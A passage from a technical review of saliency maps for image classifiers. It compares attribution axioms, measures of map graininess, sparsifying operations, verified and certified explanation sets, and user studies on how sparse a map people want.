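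Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, make the opposite complaint, that completeness is too restrictive when combined with sensitivity, the rule that unused pixels score zero. If we also require linearity, which means that the map for a sum of models is the sum of their maps, only one map is possible for the five-pixel model. We can split that model into $5x_1$, $4x_3$ and $x_4$. Only pixel 1 matters in the first part, so sensitivity gives the other pixels 0 and completeness gives pixel 1 the full 5. The other two parts work the same way, and the three maps add up to (5, 0, 4, 1, 0). Any sparser map would break at least one of the three rules.

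For smooth non-linear models, they prove that any map obeying the three rules equals the gradient at a chosen point, multiplied pixel by pixel by $x - x'$, plus a remainder. If the map also changes only gradually as the model changes, the size of the remainder is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L_x\,d\,M,$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $M$ is the greatest curvature of the model, and $L_x$ limits how strongly the map can react to a change in the model. They suggest that all such maps may therefore share the known faults of multiplying the gradient by the input, such as behaving like an edge detector. This is convincing for a nearly linear model. For an image classifier the bound is very loose, since $d$ is at least 50,176 for a 224-by-224 image and the curvature near a ReLU's kink has no upper limit.

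Abandoning the rules also has a drawback. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build maps up from very simple functions. In their introductory two-pixel example, a pixel's score is the average output when that pixel keeps its value and the other one varies evenly between 0 and 1. If the model is $5x_1$ and both pixels have the value 1, pixel 1 scores 5 and pixel 2 scores 2.5, even though the model doesn't use pixel 2. Their framework allows other building blocks, so this fault doesn't affect all of its maps, but it suggests that sensitivity is worth keeping.

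### Measuring grain

Completeness doesn't settle whether the speckle in a gradient map comes from the model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue that it does, in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They measure how grainy a map is and how far smoothing moves it from the raw gradient.

To measure grain, they break the map down into waves. Broad patches correspond to low frequencies, and sharp changes from one pixel to the next correspond to high ones. If $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$, the expected frequency is

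$$\text{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega.$$

A map with half its power at a frequency of 0.1 and half at 0.5 has an expected frequency of 0.3. A grainier map has a higher expected frequency.

Their measure of faithfulness starts from what smoothing does. With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad's average gradient is the gradient of a blurred version of the network. The map is thus an accurate description of a different model, which they call a surrogate. The explanation gap is the squared difference between the two gradients, summed over the data:

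$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx,$$

where $f$ is the network and $\tilde f$ the surrogate. Most methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so the gap is hard to compute. Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy instead, the absolute change in expected frequency:

$$\Delta\text{EF} = |\text{EF}(\nabla f) - \text{EF}(e_f)|,$$

where $e_f$ is the map from the method in question.

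The proxy ignores shifts and rotations of the map. Its supporters count this as an advantage, but it is a serious defect for anyone checking for added pixels. Moving every score in (5, 0, 4, 1, 0) one place to the right, with the last going to the front, gives (0, 5, 0, 4, 1). Each score occurs as often as before, so the proxy is zero. But at a cut-off of 2, the shifted map marks pixels 2 and 4, and neither is in the reference set {1, 3}.

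Their main theorem connects grain in the gradient to sharp changes in the network. A function with kinks contains more high frequencies than a smooth one. Informally, the theorem states that when neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, the high frequencies in the gradient map fade at a rate set by how fast they fade in the network itself. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Approximate the network by a weighted sum of kernels, which are functions that compare the image with each training image. For a ReLU network, these kernels have a sharp peak where the two images agree.
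2. Move along a row of pixels. The difference between the image and a training image changes gradually, and somewhere it crosses zero.
3. Near the crossing, treat the difference as a straight line. Moving along the row is then equivalent to moving across the kernel's peak.
4. The gradient changes abruptly at the peak, so it also changes abruptly between neighbouring pixels.

This mechanism is plausible, but the proof considers only a single training image and assumes gradual change, which rules out edges even though most photographs are full of them. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge the problem with edges and rely on experiments for support.

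### Smoothing the network instead of the map

If kinks in the network cause the grain, a network without kinks should have smoother gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU with

$$\text{SoftPlus}(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big),$$

which rounds off the corner at zero. A small $\beta$ gives a gentle curve, and as $\beta$ grows the function approaches ReLU. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in $\beta$ on three collections of images: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They repeated the training from ten random starting points for each collection and image size. The expected frequency of the raw gradient rose with $\beta$ on all three.

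The table gives their figures for Imagenette, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. The gaps are values of the proxy.

| Method | ReLU network: expected frequency | ReLU network: gap | Smoothed network (β = 0.9): expected frequency | Smoothed network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .390 | .000 | .202 | .000 |
| SmoothGrad | .286 | .104 | .196 | .005 |
| Grad-CAM | .293 | .097 | .177 | .025 |
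| Integrated Gradients | .396 | .007 | .205 | .003 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by about a quarter. Smoothing the network itself lowers it by almost half, and applying SmoothGrad after that lowers it only a little more. This is good evidence that much of the grain comes from the network's kinks, at least in small convolutional networks. Integrated Gradients is as grainy as the raw gradient, so a complete map can still be grainy.

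Expected frequency measures a map's smoothness, not its number of important pixels, so the experiment has less to do with sparsity than it might appear. Mehrpanah and colleagues also replace each score with its rank before measuring. A map with nearly all its score in one pixel can therefore have the same expected frequency as a map with almost equal scores, as long as the pixels rank in the same order.

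The zeros in the table are also true by definition, because the raw gradient has no surrogate. Its gap is zero on every network, however badly it explains the prediction. The .202 is for the smoothed network, which is a new model, so it doesn't improve the ReLU network's map or help someone who has to explain a decision the ReLU network has already made.

The new model may also be less accurate. Smoothed networks train more slowly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training the Imagenette networks once they reached 60 per cent accuracy on held-out images. When they trained the networks for about 200 epochs instead, the smoothed ones ended up less accurate than the ReLU network, and the difference in grain was less clear. They interpret the lost accuracy as a result of learning less fine detail. If that is right, some of that detail made the ReLU network more accurate, which supports showing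 it. But they also note that ReLU networks benefit from established ways of choosing the starting weights, which could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

Results on larger networks are mixed. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the raw gradient has an expected frequency of .222, and SmoothGrad changes it by only .001. Mehrpanah and colleagues' theory predicts a smoother gradient with GELU than with ReLU, because GELU is a smoother function. When they trained transformers from scratch on Imagenette, however, the ReLU one had the slightly smoother gradient (.239 against .248). They suggest that transformers may correspond to a different kind of kernel.

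The preprint of *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* misstates Grad-CAM's expected frequency on the convolutional network ResNet50 as 1.133. The conference version has .133, which matches the gap of .130 that the preprint gives between Grad-CAM and the raw gradient, whose expected frequency is .263. A value of 1.133 would imply a gap of .870. Grad-CAM's map is therefore the smoothest of those compared on this network, with about half the raw gradient's expected frequency, whereas the wrong figure would make it the grainiest by a wide margin.

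### Whether the speckle belongs to the model

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, reject the idea that the speckle is mostly informative. They argue that a ReLU unit passes on any positive signal, whether or not it helps to tell the classes apart. If the network doesn't filter out the background, background pixels still affect the output and get non-zero gradients. These gradients can be small in the later layers and grow as backpropagation multiplies them layer by layer back to the pixels.

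Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels and trained a convolutional network on the result. The corner held no information about the class, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. The gradient maps still gave the corner non-zero scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be unfaithful, but caution that this doesn't mean all the speckle is irrelevant.

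A defender of the full map can reasonably reply that this experiment doesn't establish that the model ignores the corner. The corner is useless for the task, but the non-zero gradients mean that the network does respond to it. This is unsurprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and can't easily learn to ignore one corner. A map with a blank corner would hide this sensitivity, and someone worried about image tampering would want to know about it.

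A second experiment comes closer to measuring what the network uses. Kim and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images, separated the object from the background with hand-made or computed masks, and switched off the network's internal activations in one region or the other, a few at a time. They then measured the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score. Switching off object activations reduced this gap more than switching off background activations. Yet object and background features seemed to survive in the internal layers about equally often, although Kim and colleagues judged this by eye and left the measurement to later work. These results suggest that the background matters somewhat, but less than its share of the speckle implies.

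They also removed the highest-scoring pixels from all the images and trained new networks on what was left. The better a map is at finding informative pixels, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be. Accuracy, averaged over different amounts of removal, was 0.557 with the raw gradient, 0.554 with SmoothGrad and 0.556 with pixels chosen at random. The highest-scoring pixels in the gradient map therefore carried about as much class information as random ones, which is evidence against reading the raw gradient as a ranking of useful pixels. It is weaker evidence about the original network, because a new network can learn to use whatever information remains.

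Part of the disagreement comes from treating the gradient as a measure of contribution. The one-input model $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ shows the problem. Its output never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. A slope of −9 correctly describes the model at a point but is a terrible explanation of why the output there is close to $x$. Integrated Gradients from 0 to 1 gives the input a much more sensible score of about 1.01. The case for showing everything is therefore stronger for complete scores than for the raw gradient, even though the raw gradient counts as perfectly faithful under the explanation gap.

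The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose, Rectified Gradient, has the opposite problem. At each layer it multiplies every unit's activation by its gradient and blocks the units whose product falls below a threshold. In their main visual comparisons, the threshold was high enough to block 98 per cent. They illustrate the rule with

$$f = a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$$

at the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. The contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, the rule picks $a_2$, because Kim and colleagues want the evidence in favour of the class. A complete map would give by far the largest score to $a_3$, which drags the output down to −77. So some of the cleaner look comes from discarding evidence that the model uses.

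It is still unclear whether the speckle reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes this uncertainty, then smooths the speckle away with SmoothGrad. A useful test would change only the speckled pixels, by amounts that occur in real photographs, and compare the effect with that of equal changes to other pixels. If neither change moved the output much, smoothing would lose little.

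Even if the speckle is real, a map that shows everything may be too crowded to read. A partial solution is to keep the complete scores and state how much of the output the displayed pixels account for. In the first example, the map of the dog's face would be labeled "4 out of 10" to show that it is only part of the explanation.

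## The case for removing pixels and never adding them

There is a good argument that adding a pixel is a much worse error than omitting one. In the five-pixel model, $f = 5x_1 + 4x_3 + x_4$, the map {1} omits pixel 3 but correctly shows that the model uses pixel 1. The map {1, 2} leads the reader to believe that pixel 2 affects the output, which is false. On this view, a sparser map may omit pixels from the reference set but may never mark a pixel outside it.

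An added pixel can also send people to the wrong part of the image. Suppose a network detects a disease from a shadow in the left lung. A sparser map that shows only half of the shadow still directs a radiologist to the left lung, but a map that marks a patch of the right lung instead directs them to the wrong lung.

Omissions are also easier to disclose, with a label such as "4 out of 10". A label can't disclose a wrongly added pixel in the same way, because anyone who knew which pixel was wrong would remove it.

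### The dummy axiom

The axiom behind this view is Sensitivity(b), the rule that a pixel scores zero if the function does not depend on it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call it Dummy. In their definition, feature $i$ is a dummy if

$$f(x_i;\, x_{N\setminus i}) = f(x'_i;\, x_{N\setminus i})$$

for any two values $x_i$ and $x'_i$ and every setting of the other features, and every dummy must score zero. Pixels 2 and 5 of the five-pixel model are dummies.

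The axiom doesn't make additions worse than omissions. Sundararajan and colleagues pair it with Sensitivity(a), which says that if the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel and the outputs differ, that pixel must have a non-zero score. The raw gradient violates Sensitivity(a) wherever the function has gone flat. Since the axioms forbid both errors, the claim that additions are worse depends on the argument about readers.

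Some well-known methods break the dummy axiom. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a feature's average effect on the output when the features are revealed one at a time, in every possible order. One version uses the data to fill in the unrevealed features based on the revealed ones. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to the function $y^2$ of two features, $x$ and $y$. In their data, $x$ and $y$ are very rarely both 5. Otherwise $x$ is 1, and $y$ is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is about 2.5.

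For the input (5, 5), the output is 25. Learning that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is also 5, so learning either feature first raises the expected output by 22.5. The first feature gets the full 22.5, so each gets 11.25 on average, even though the function does not depend on $x$.

The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on real data to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features. Seven of the features got zero weight, but the method still gave them non-zero scores, while a version with a fixed baseline gave them zero. They point out that in a fairness check, such scores could convince people that a model uses a feature it is not supposed to use, even when it doesn't.

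This matters for photographs because neighbouring pixels are often similar. A method that estimates the removed pixels from the remaining ones can credit a pixel the model doesn't use because it helps predict a neighbour the model does use. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) confirms that conditional Shapley values break the axiom. Marginal Shapley values always give an unused feature zero because they ignore the correlation between known and missing features.

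Some researchers prefer a weaker axiom. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) requires a feature to score zero only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data depends on it. This is reasonable for explaining the model together with its data. But it would allow nonzero scores for nearly every pixel of a photograph, so it is little help for finding which pixels the model uses.

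Even the strict axiom excludes few pixels for an ordinary deep network, unless the network was designed so that some pixels cannot affect its output. *AttributionLab* (2023) adds that it is hard to prove whether a method obeys such axioms on a neural network.

The containment rule, $S \subseteq R$, is easier to check and excludes more. With R = {1, 3}, it excludes pixel 4 as well as pixels 2 and 5. However, its reliability depends on the reference set. If R came from an earlier map that wrongly included pixel 2, so that R = {1, 2, 3}, the map {2} would satisfy the rule but show nothing that the model uses.

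### When an omission does more harm

Leaving out an important pixel is a milder error than adding an unimportant one if people take blank areas to mean "no information", because a partial map then doesn't mislead them. But if they take blank areas to mean "the model didn't use this", every omitted pixel gives them a false belief too.

This is a serious problem for anyone looking for faults in a model. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared school buses with minivans on the network VGG16. Their masks have a separate value for each colour channel, so they can show which colours the network relies on. The masks for minivans mostly kept edges, while yellow dominated the masks for school buses. To check this, the researchers swapped the colour channels of the photographs. About 83 per cent of the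 21 correctly classified minivans kept their label, but only about 8 per cent of the 42 school buses did. For 80 ImageNet classes, the swap made the network misclassify at least 75 per cent of the images.

An ordinary saliency map has one score per pixel, so it could mark the side of the bus correctly and still not show that the colour matters. An auditor might then approve a network that would fail on a white school bus. A few added pixels in the road would do much less damage, because the auditor could change them, run the network again and see that the output didn't change. Nothing in the map would prompt the auditor to run such a test on an omitted cue.

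Sundararajan and Najmi's fairness check is also an audit, but the error there is adding a feature that the model doesn't use. The auditor can expose this false alarm in the same way, by changing the feature and seeing that the output stays the same. The case against additions is therefore weak for an auditor who can run the model, and strongest when people act on the marked pixels without checking them, as the radiologist might.

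### Which operations add pixels

Raising the cut-off on a fixed map can never add a pixel. Any pixel that reaches the higher cut-off also reaches the lower one, so the new set is a subset of the old one. In the five-pixel model, raising the cut-off from 2 to 5 shrinks the set from {1, 3} to {1}.

Another way to make a map sparser is to look for new scores $w$ that stay close to the old scores $g$ but have a small total size:

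$$\min_w \;\sum_i (w_i - g_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

We can solve for each pixel's score separately. For a positive score, setting the derivative to zero gives $2(w_i - g_i) + \lambda = 0$, so $w_i = g_i - \lambda/2$. If $g_i$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best $w_i$ is zero. Negative scores shrink towards zero in the same way. This method is called soft thresholding. With $\lambda = 6$, each score in the gradient (5, 0, 4, 1, 0) shrinks by 3, but not below zero, which gives (2, 0, 1, 0, 0).

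Averaging, by contrast, can highlight a pixel that the model doesn't use. If we replace each score with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, treating scores beyond the ends as zero, pixel 2's score rises from 0 to (5 + 0 + 4)/3 = 3, which is now the highest of all.

| Operation | Scores | Marked at a cut-off of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0, 4, 1, 0) | {1, 3} |
| Soft thresholding, λ = 6 | (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) | {1} |
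| Averaging with neighbours | (1.67, 3, 1.67, 1.67, 0.33) | {2} |

Both operations reduce the number of marked pixels from two to one. If we only counted pixels, they would look equally good.

The results differ because soft thresholding, unlike averaging, keeps the pixels in the same order. If the order stays the same, both sets come from the top of a single ranking, so the smaller set must lie inside the larger one. The only complication is ties. Soft thresholding leaves pixels 2, 4 and 5 all at zero, so a rule that always marked three pixels would have to choose one of them arbitrarily.

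Enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse grid has an effect similar to averaging. In a non-linear network, SmoothGrad can also change the pixels' order of importance and add pixels, even though it doesn't mix neighbouring ones.

A penalty on the total size doesn't prevent additions by itself. Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game has such a penalty, but it also takes account of the network's output, which depends on all the pixels together, so the mask may settle on pixels that scored low in the earlier map. Backward selection on the five-pixel model found {3, 4} as its second sufficient set, for example, and pixel 4 is not in R. (The model does use pixel 4, so this addition may simply be redundant evidence.)

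It is better to enforce the rule by searching inside R from the start than by running any method and then deleting every pixel outside R. Deleting afterward is easier, but after averaging it would remove pixel 2 and leave an empty map. If we set the pixels outside {1, 3} to zero, the output is 9. With a threshold of 5, backward selection can then drop pixel 3 and stop at {1}. With a threshold of 10 there is no solution, because even the whole reference set gives only 9. The user would have to lower the threshold or accept a larger reference set.

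### Masks that cannot invent evidence

A mask can create evidence that was not in the image, even if it only removes pixels. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and both pixels have the value 1. The neuron is inactive. Replacing pixel 2 with zero raises the neuron's activation to 1, so the masked image contains a feature that the original lacked.

Wagner and colleagues designed a rule against this. Let $h_i^l(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ on the original image, and let $e$ be the masked image. For non-negative activations, they require

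$$0 \le h_i^l(e) \le h_i^l(x),$$

with the inequalities reversed for negative ones. A neuron may become less active, but not more active than it was on the original image. In the example, the rule forbids removing pixel 2 while keeping pixel 1.

Wagner and colleagues filter the gradients during the search to keep neurons within their permitted ranges. If a neuron is outside its range, the gradient of the network's output cannot pass back through it. This makes violations much less likely, but a step of the search can still push a neuron out of its range, so the inequality is not guaranteed. Adding layers that clip the activations would have enforced it, but would also have changed the network they wanted to explain.

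They tested the filter by trying to explain a class that was not in the picture. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a network classified with at least 99.5 per cent confidence, chose the class to which it gave the lowest probability, and searched for a mask that would produce this class. The correct result was an empty mask. Without the filter, the search produced the absent class for every photograph on all four networks. With the filter, it did so for 0.2 per cent of them on VGG16 and for none on AlexNet, ResNet50 or GoogleNet. For one photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, the unfiltered search produced a mask that VGG16 classified as a limousine with a probability of 1.

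When Wagner and colleagues explained the correct class, "agama", for the same photograph, the unfiltered mask was much sparser than the filtered one. They suspect that the unfiltered search had introduced new structures that let it keep fewer pixels. This is only one example, but it is the kind of addition the rule should prevent.

The filter didn't hurt the results on the deletion test, where a lower score is better. The method scored 0.064 on ResNet50, while the next best method, RISE, scored 0.108. RISE averages many random masks, weighted by the network's response to each. Some of the new method's advantage is expected because Wagner and colleagues made its masks by searching for pixels whose removal lowers the prediction, which is also what the test measures.

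The filter stops the mask from producing features that the image didn't contain, but the map can still add pixels from features that are in the image but don't contribute to the prediction. The filter doesn't guarantee a sparse map either. *HyenaPixel* (2024) applied the method to newer networks and found that explanations for transformers were smoother and denser than those for classical convolutional networks. Networks with attention also highlighted areas with little detail, such as the roof of a house.

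### Sets that only shrink

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, developed a search that does guarantee containment. They call a set of pixels sufficient if the prediction stays the same whenever those pixels keep their values and the others change by at most a small amount, $\epsilon$. This definition needs no baseline. To check sufficiency, they use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on what a network can output. Verifiers are slow on large networks, so the search first checks a smaller one.

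They make the smaller network by merging neurons that behave alike. It gives a range for each class instead of a single score, and the range always contains the original network's score. If the bottom of the predicted class's range is at least as high as the top of every other class's range, the set is sufficient for the original network too. The search works like this:

1. Start with every pixel in the set and a network that has 10 per cent of the original neurons.
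2. Take the next pixel and check whether the set would still be sufficient without it. If so, remove it for good.
3. If the check fails, take an image for which it fails and run the original network on that image. If the prediction changes, the pixel must stay.
4. If the prediction doesn't change, the merging may have caused the failure. Restore some of the neurons and check again.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs and predicts class 2. With inputs 2 and 3 fixed, the small network gives class 1 a range of 12 to 28 and class 2 a range of 31 to 59, so {2, 3} is sufficient. With only input 3 fixed, the ranges overlap (4 to 28 and 17 to 59), so the check is inconclusive. Restoring some neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which shows that {3} is sufficient. The set shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {2, 3} to {3}.

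The sets are nested because the refined network's ranges lie inside those of the smaller network and still contain the original network's scores. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore also sufficient for the refined and original networks, so the search can continue from the current set after each refinement and never has to put a pixel back. A fresh search could instead end up with a sufficient set elsewhere in the image, rather than a subset of the current one.

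The final set is minimal in a stronger sense than the 1-minimal sets found with a fixed baseline. Here, fixing one more pixel only rules out some of the possible changes, so it can never make a sufficient set insufficient. Therefore, if no single pixel can be removed, no group of pixels can be removed either. The image may still contain a smaller sufficient set.

Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the same search on the full network, using MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The sizes in the table are averages with the search limited to 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB. The times are averages for complete searches.

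| Images | Pixels per image | Set size, refinement | Set size, full network | Seconds, refinement | Seconds, full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 204 | 409 | 122 | 208 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 308 | 449 | 1,181 | 1,838 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 231 | 502 | 10,235 | 23,504 |

The sets are smaller because the search is faster, since both searches would reach the same set given enough time. Even with refinement, processing one traffic sign takes nearly three hours, on a small network and an image with about a fiftieth of the pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph. The method is therefore promising but not yet practical for ordinary image classifiers.

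The order in which the search tries pixels also affects the result. On MNIST, the average set had 153 pixels when the search started with the pixels the network was least sensitive to, and 231 when it went through them by position. Each run produces nested sets, but the final set of one run may contain pixels that another run removed.

A bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only small changes. Bassan and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and to 0.001 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the five-pixel classifier predicts its class whenever the output is at least 5. If every pixel can change by 0.01, the output can fall only from 10 to 9.9, so the prediction never changes and the empty set is sufficient. The search would return an empty map even though the model uses three pixels. On MNIST, the average size rose from 59 pixels to 219 as $\epsilon$ rose from 0.007 to 0.012. The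 size therefore depends as much on the chosen $\epsilon$ as on how many pixels the network uses.

The same caution applies to the comparison with the Sufficient Input Subsets of Carter and colleagues. Those subsets passed Bassan and colleagues' sufficiency test on none of the CIFAR-10 images and 6 per cent of the traffic signs, but Carter and colleagues designed their procedure for a fixed baseline, which is a different requirement from the one tested.

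### Pixels that stay important under noise

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) offer a different guarantee, which concerns the stability of the map. They add random noise to 100 copies of an image, compute a saliency map for each copy and record which pixels are in the top K per cent. They certify a pixel as important if its probability of being in the top K per cent is above a threshold $\tau$, and as unimportant if its probability of being outside the top K per cent is above $\tau$. They leave all other pixels undecided.

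The certified label then stays the same for any change to the image whose total size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this gives 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. Because they estimate the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. It covers very small changes. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 image, each value can move by less than 0.0003.

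Lowering K can't add a certified pixel, at least with exact probabilities, because any pixel in the top 5 per cent of a map is also in the top 50 per cent. But the guarantee applies to the vote among noisy copies, not to the map of the original image. A pixel can be in the top 5 per cent for most of the copies but not for the original. If the original map is the reference set, the certified map would then add a pixel.

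The certificate also doesn't show that the model uses the pixel. A method that ignores the model and marks the left half of every image would get a certificate for every pixel, because noise never changes its map. Anani and colleagues found a similar problem with gradient maps computed at the last spatial layer of the network ResNet-18, which showed almost the same grid pattern every time. These maps had very high certification rates, but when four images of different classes were combined into one, the maps were no better than chance at marking the image that matched the class being explained.

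RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules, best balanced stability and correct location. Raw pixel-level gradients were often in the right place but had almost no certified pixels. This is a good reason not to treat stability as a substitute for faithfulness.

The undecided label is still useful because it separates pixels about which the map provides no information from pixels that it ranks low. This partly solves the problem of readers assuming that every blank area is unused. But "unimportant" only means outside the top K per cent. In the five-pixel model, the top 40 per cent is {1, 3}, so pixel 4 would be certified unimportant even though the model uses it.

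## The case for letting the task set the balance

Unlike the three previous views, the fourth is that no single balance is right for everybody, because a saliency map is a summary made for a purpose. Boggust and colleagues point out that a wholly accurate account of a network would be something like a printout of its weights, which nobody could use. Every map therefore leaves something out, and what it can safely leave out depends on what the reader wants to use it for.

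*What Makes a Good Explanation?* gives two examples. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a list of features with no false positives, since any effort spent on a feature that doesn't affect the decision is wasted. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions may prefer a list with some false positives, which she can weed out using what she knows about proteins, to one that makes her miss a discovery. If that is right, the claim that additions are the worse error holds only for some readers, since the scientist minds omissions more.

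### What nine users asked for

Boggust and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that proposed saliency methods and 33 evaluations of such methods, and drew up ten attributes that a user might care about. These include minimality and perceptual correspondence, which means that what a person sees in the map matches the real importance of the features. They object to calling evaluations "tests" or "axioms", because these words suggest that an ideal method would pass all of them.

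They then interviewed three machine-learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. Two of the nine rated minimality as essential, three as nice to have and four as unimportant.

The computational biologist, one of the two, worked with models that take long sequences of amino acids as input. Biochemists study the maps to see whether the model has learned real biology, and if a map marked hundreds of amino acids, they might have to analyse the interactions between all of them. But Boggust and colleagues note that some tasks in the field use sequences of only nine amino acids, and a user might well prefer to see every one that influences the prediction in those cases.

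One of the method developers said they wanted a less minimal map. This developer examines a few inputs by hand to check that a model hasn't learned spurious correlations, and worried that a minimal map would show only what the prediction needs. That worry is justified, because a minimal map can leave out a spurious feature. In the five-pixel model, the minimal set {1} leaves out pixel 3, so the map would hide a photographer's watermark if pixel 3 belonged to one. For the cancer classifier that relied on rulers, however, a minimal map exposes the fault. A minimal map reveals a spurious feature only if the small set includes it, and the developer can't know that beforehand.

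The radiologist didn't need a minimal map either, because they were used to noise in medical images. This goes against the common assumption that people outside machine learning want clean maps.

These are the stated preferences of nine interviewees, four of whom Boggust and colleagues recruited through their own professional network. The eight who had used saliency methods before had mostly chosen them because they were popular, so some may not have thought about minimality before the interview. Nobody measured whether they worked better with the maps they asked for.

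### What helped people do a task

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* does measure this, though not with images. Participants saw four to eleven measurements of an imaginary alien, along with a weight for each that explained the output of a hidden function. The researchers recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each person studied 10 solved examples, then answered 30 questions.

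The researchers prepared four kinds of explanation for each function, making each as faithful as possible within its constraint:

- The faithful kind had no constraint, and usually gave the function's true weights near the input.
- The sparse kind had at most two non-zero weights.
- The robust kind used the same weights for every input.
- The last kind was both sparse and robust.

They first tried these on simulated users, which were small decision trees trained to do the tasks, and then tested the clearest differences on people.

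| Task | Best in simulation | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor use a forbidden measurement? | Faithful | Faithful beat all three others |
| Will the risk score go up or down if one measurement changes? | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse; among the top half of participants it beat all three |
| Is the alien healthy or sick? | Faithful and sparse, about equal | Faithful beat only the sparse and robust kind; among the top half it also beat robust |
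| The same question under time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences; among the top half, sparse beat faithful |

Of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted, 7 held in the full sample of participants and 13 in the top-scoring half, and none was reversed. The result for the top half is somewhat suspect because the researchers picked that half after the test, and with a median of 10 people in each condition, it leaves about five per condition. They also chose functions that they knew would produce trade-offs, so although the study is decent evidence that the best explanation can differ from task to task, it doesn't measure how often that happens.

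For saliency maps, the details of the explanations matter more than the overall score. On the forbidden-measurement task, the sparse explanation kept only the two largest weights from the faithful one, so it obeyed the containment rule, but it still did worse. The forbidden measurement, the alien's glow, often had a true weight of only about 0.05, so the sparse explanation left it out. The screen showed "Glow (forbidden): 0", and several participants reasonably concluded that the doctor hadn't used it. One complained that the explanation showed zero for glow even in the training examples where the doctor had used it.

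The omission clearly did harm here, but the screen also gave false information by displaying 0 when it could have displayed "not shown". Nobody tested whether people would have done better with that label.

I don't think the result under time pressure supports trading some faithfulness for brevity when people are in a hurry. The hidden function in that task used only one measurement at a time, so a sparse explanation could be perfectly faithful. To make the "faithful" version longer, the researchers shifted some of the weights that were truly zero up or down by 0.6. The people who did better with the sparse version were therefore being compared with people who had been shown false weights. The extra length and the false weights may both have slowed that second group down, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

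The robust explanation did well on the risk-score task for yet another reason. For each measurement $x$, the function adds a wave to a straight line, for example $5\sin(20x) + 20x$. Its slope is $100\cos(20x) + 20$, which swings between −80 and 120. A faithful explanation reports the slope at one point, which is nearly useless for predicting the effect of a larger change. The robust explanation gave the 20. This is also a true fact about the function, and it is the one the question was about. (Many participants with robust explanations worked out the trend from the examples and ignored the explanation, so it may deserve only part of the credit.)

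### A user study with photographs

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, gave graduates in information and communication technology real saliency maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients flow back to the pixels and tends to draw edges. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps, estimated how often the network ResNet50 gets that class right, and guessed which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. The analysis covers 166 people.

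| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong guesses about single photographs, per cent | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| "Sparseness" score | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy score | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |

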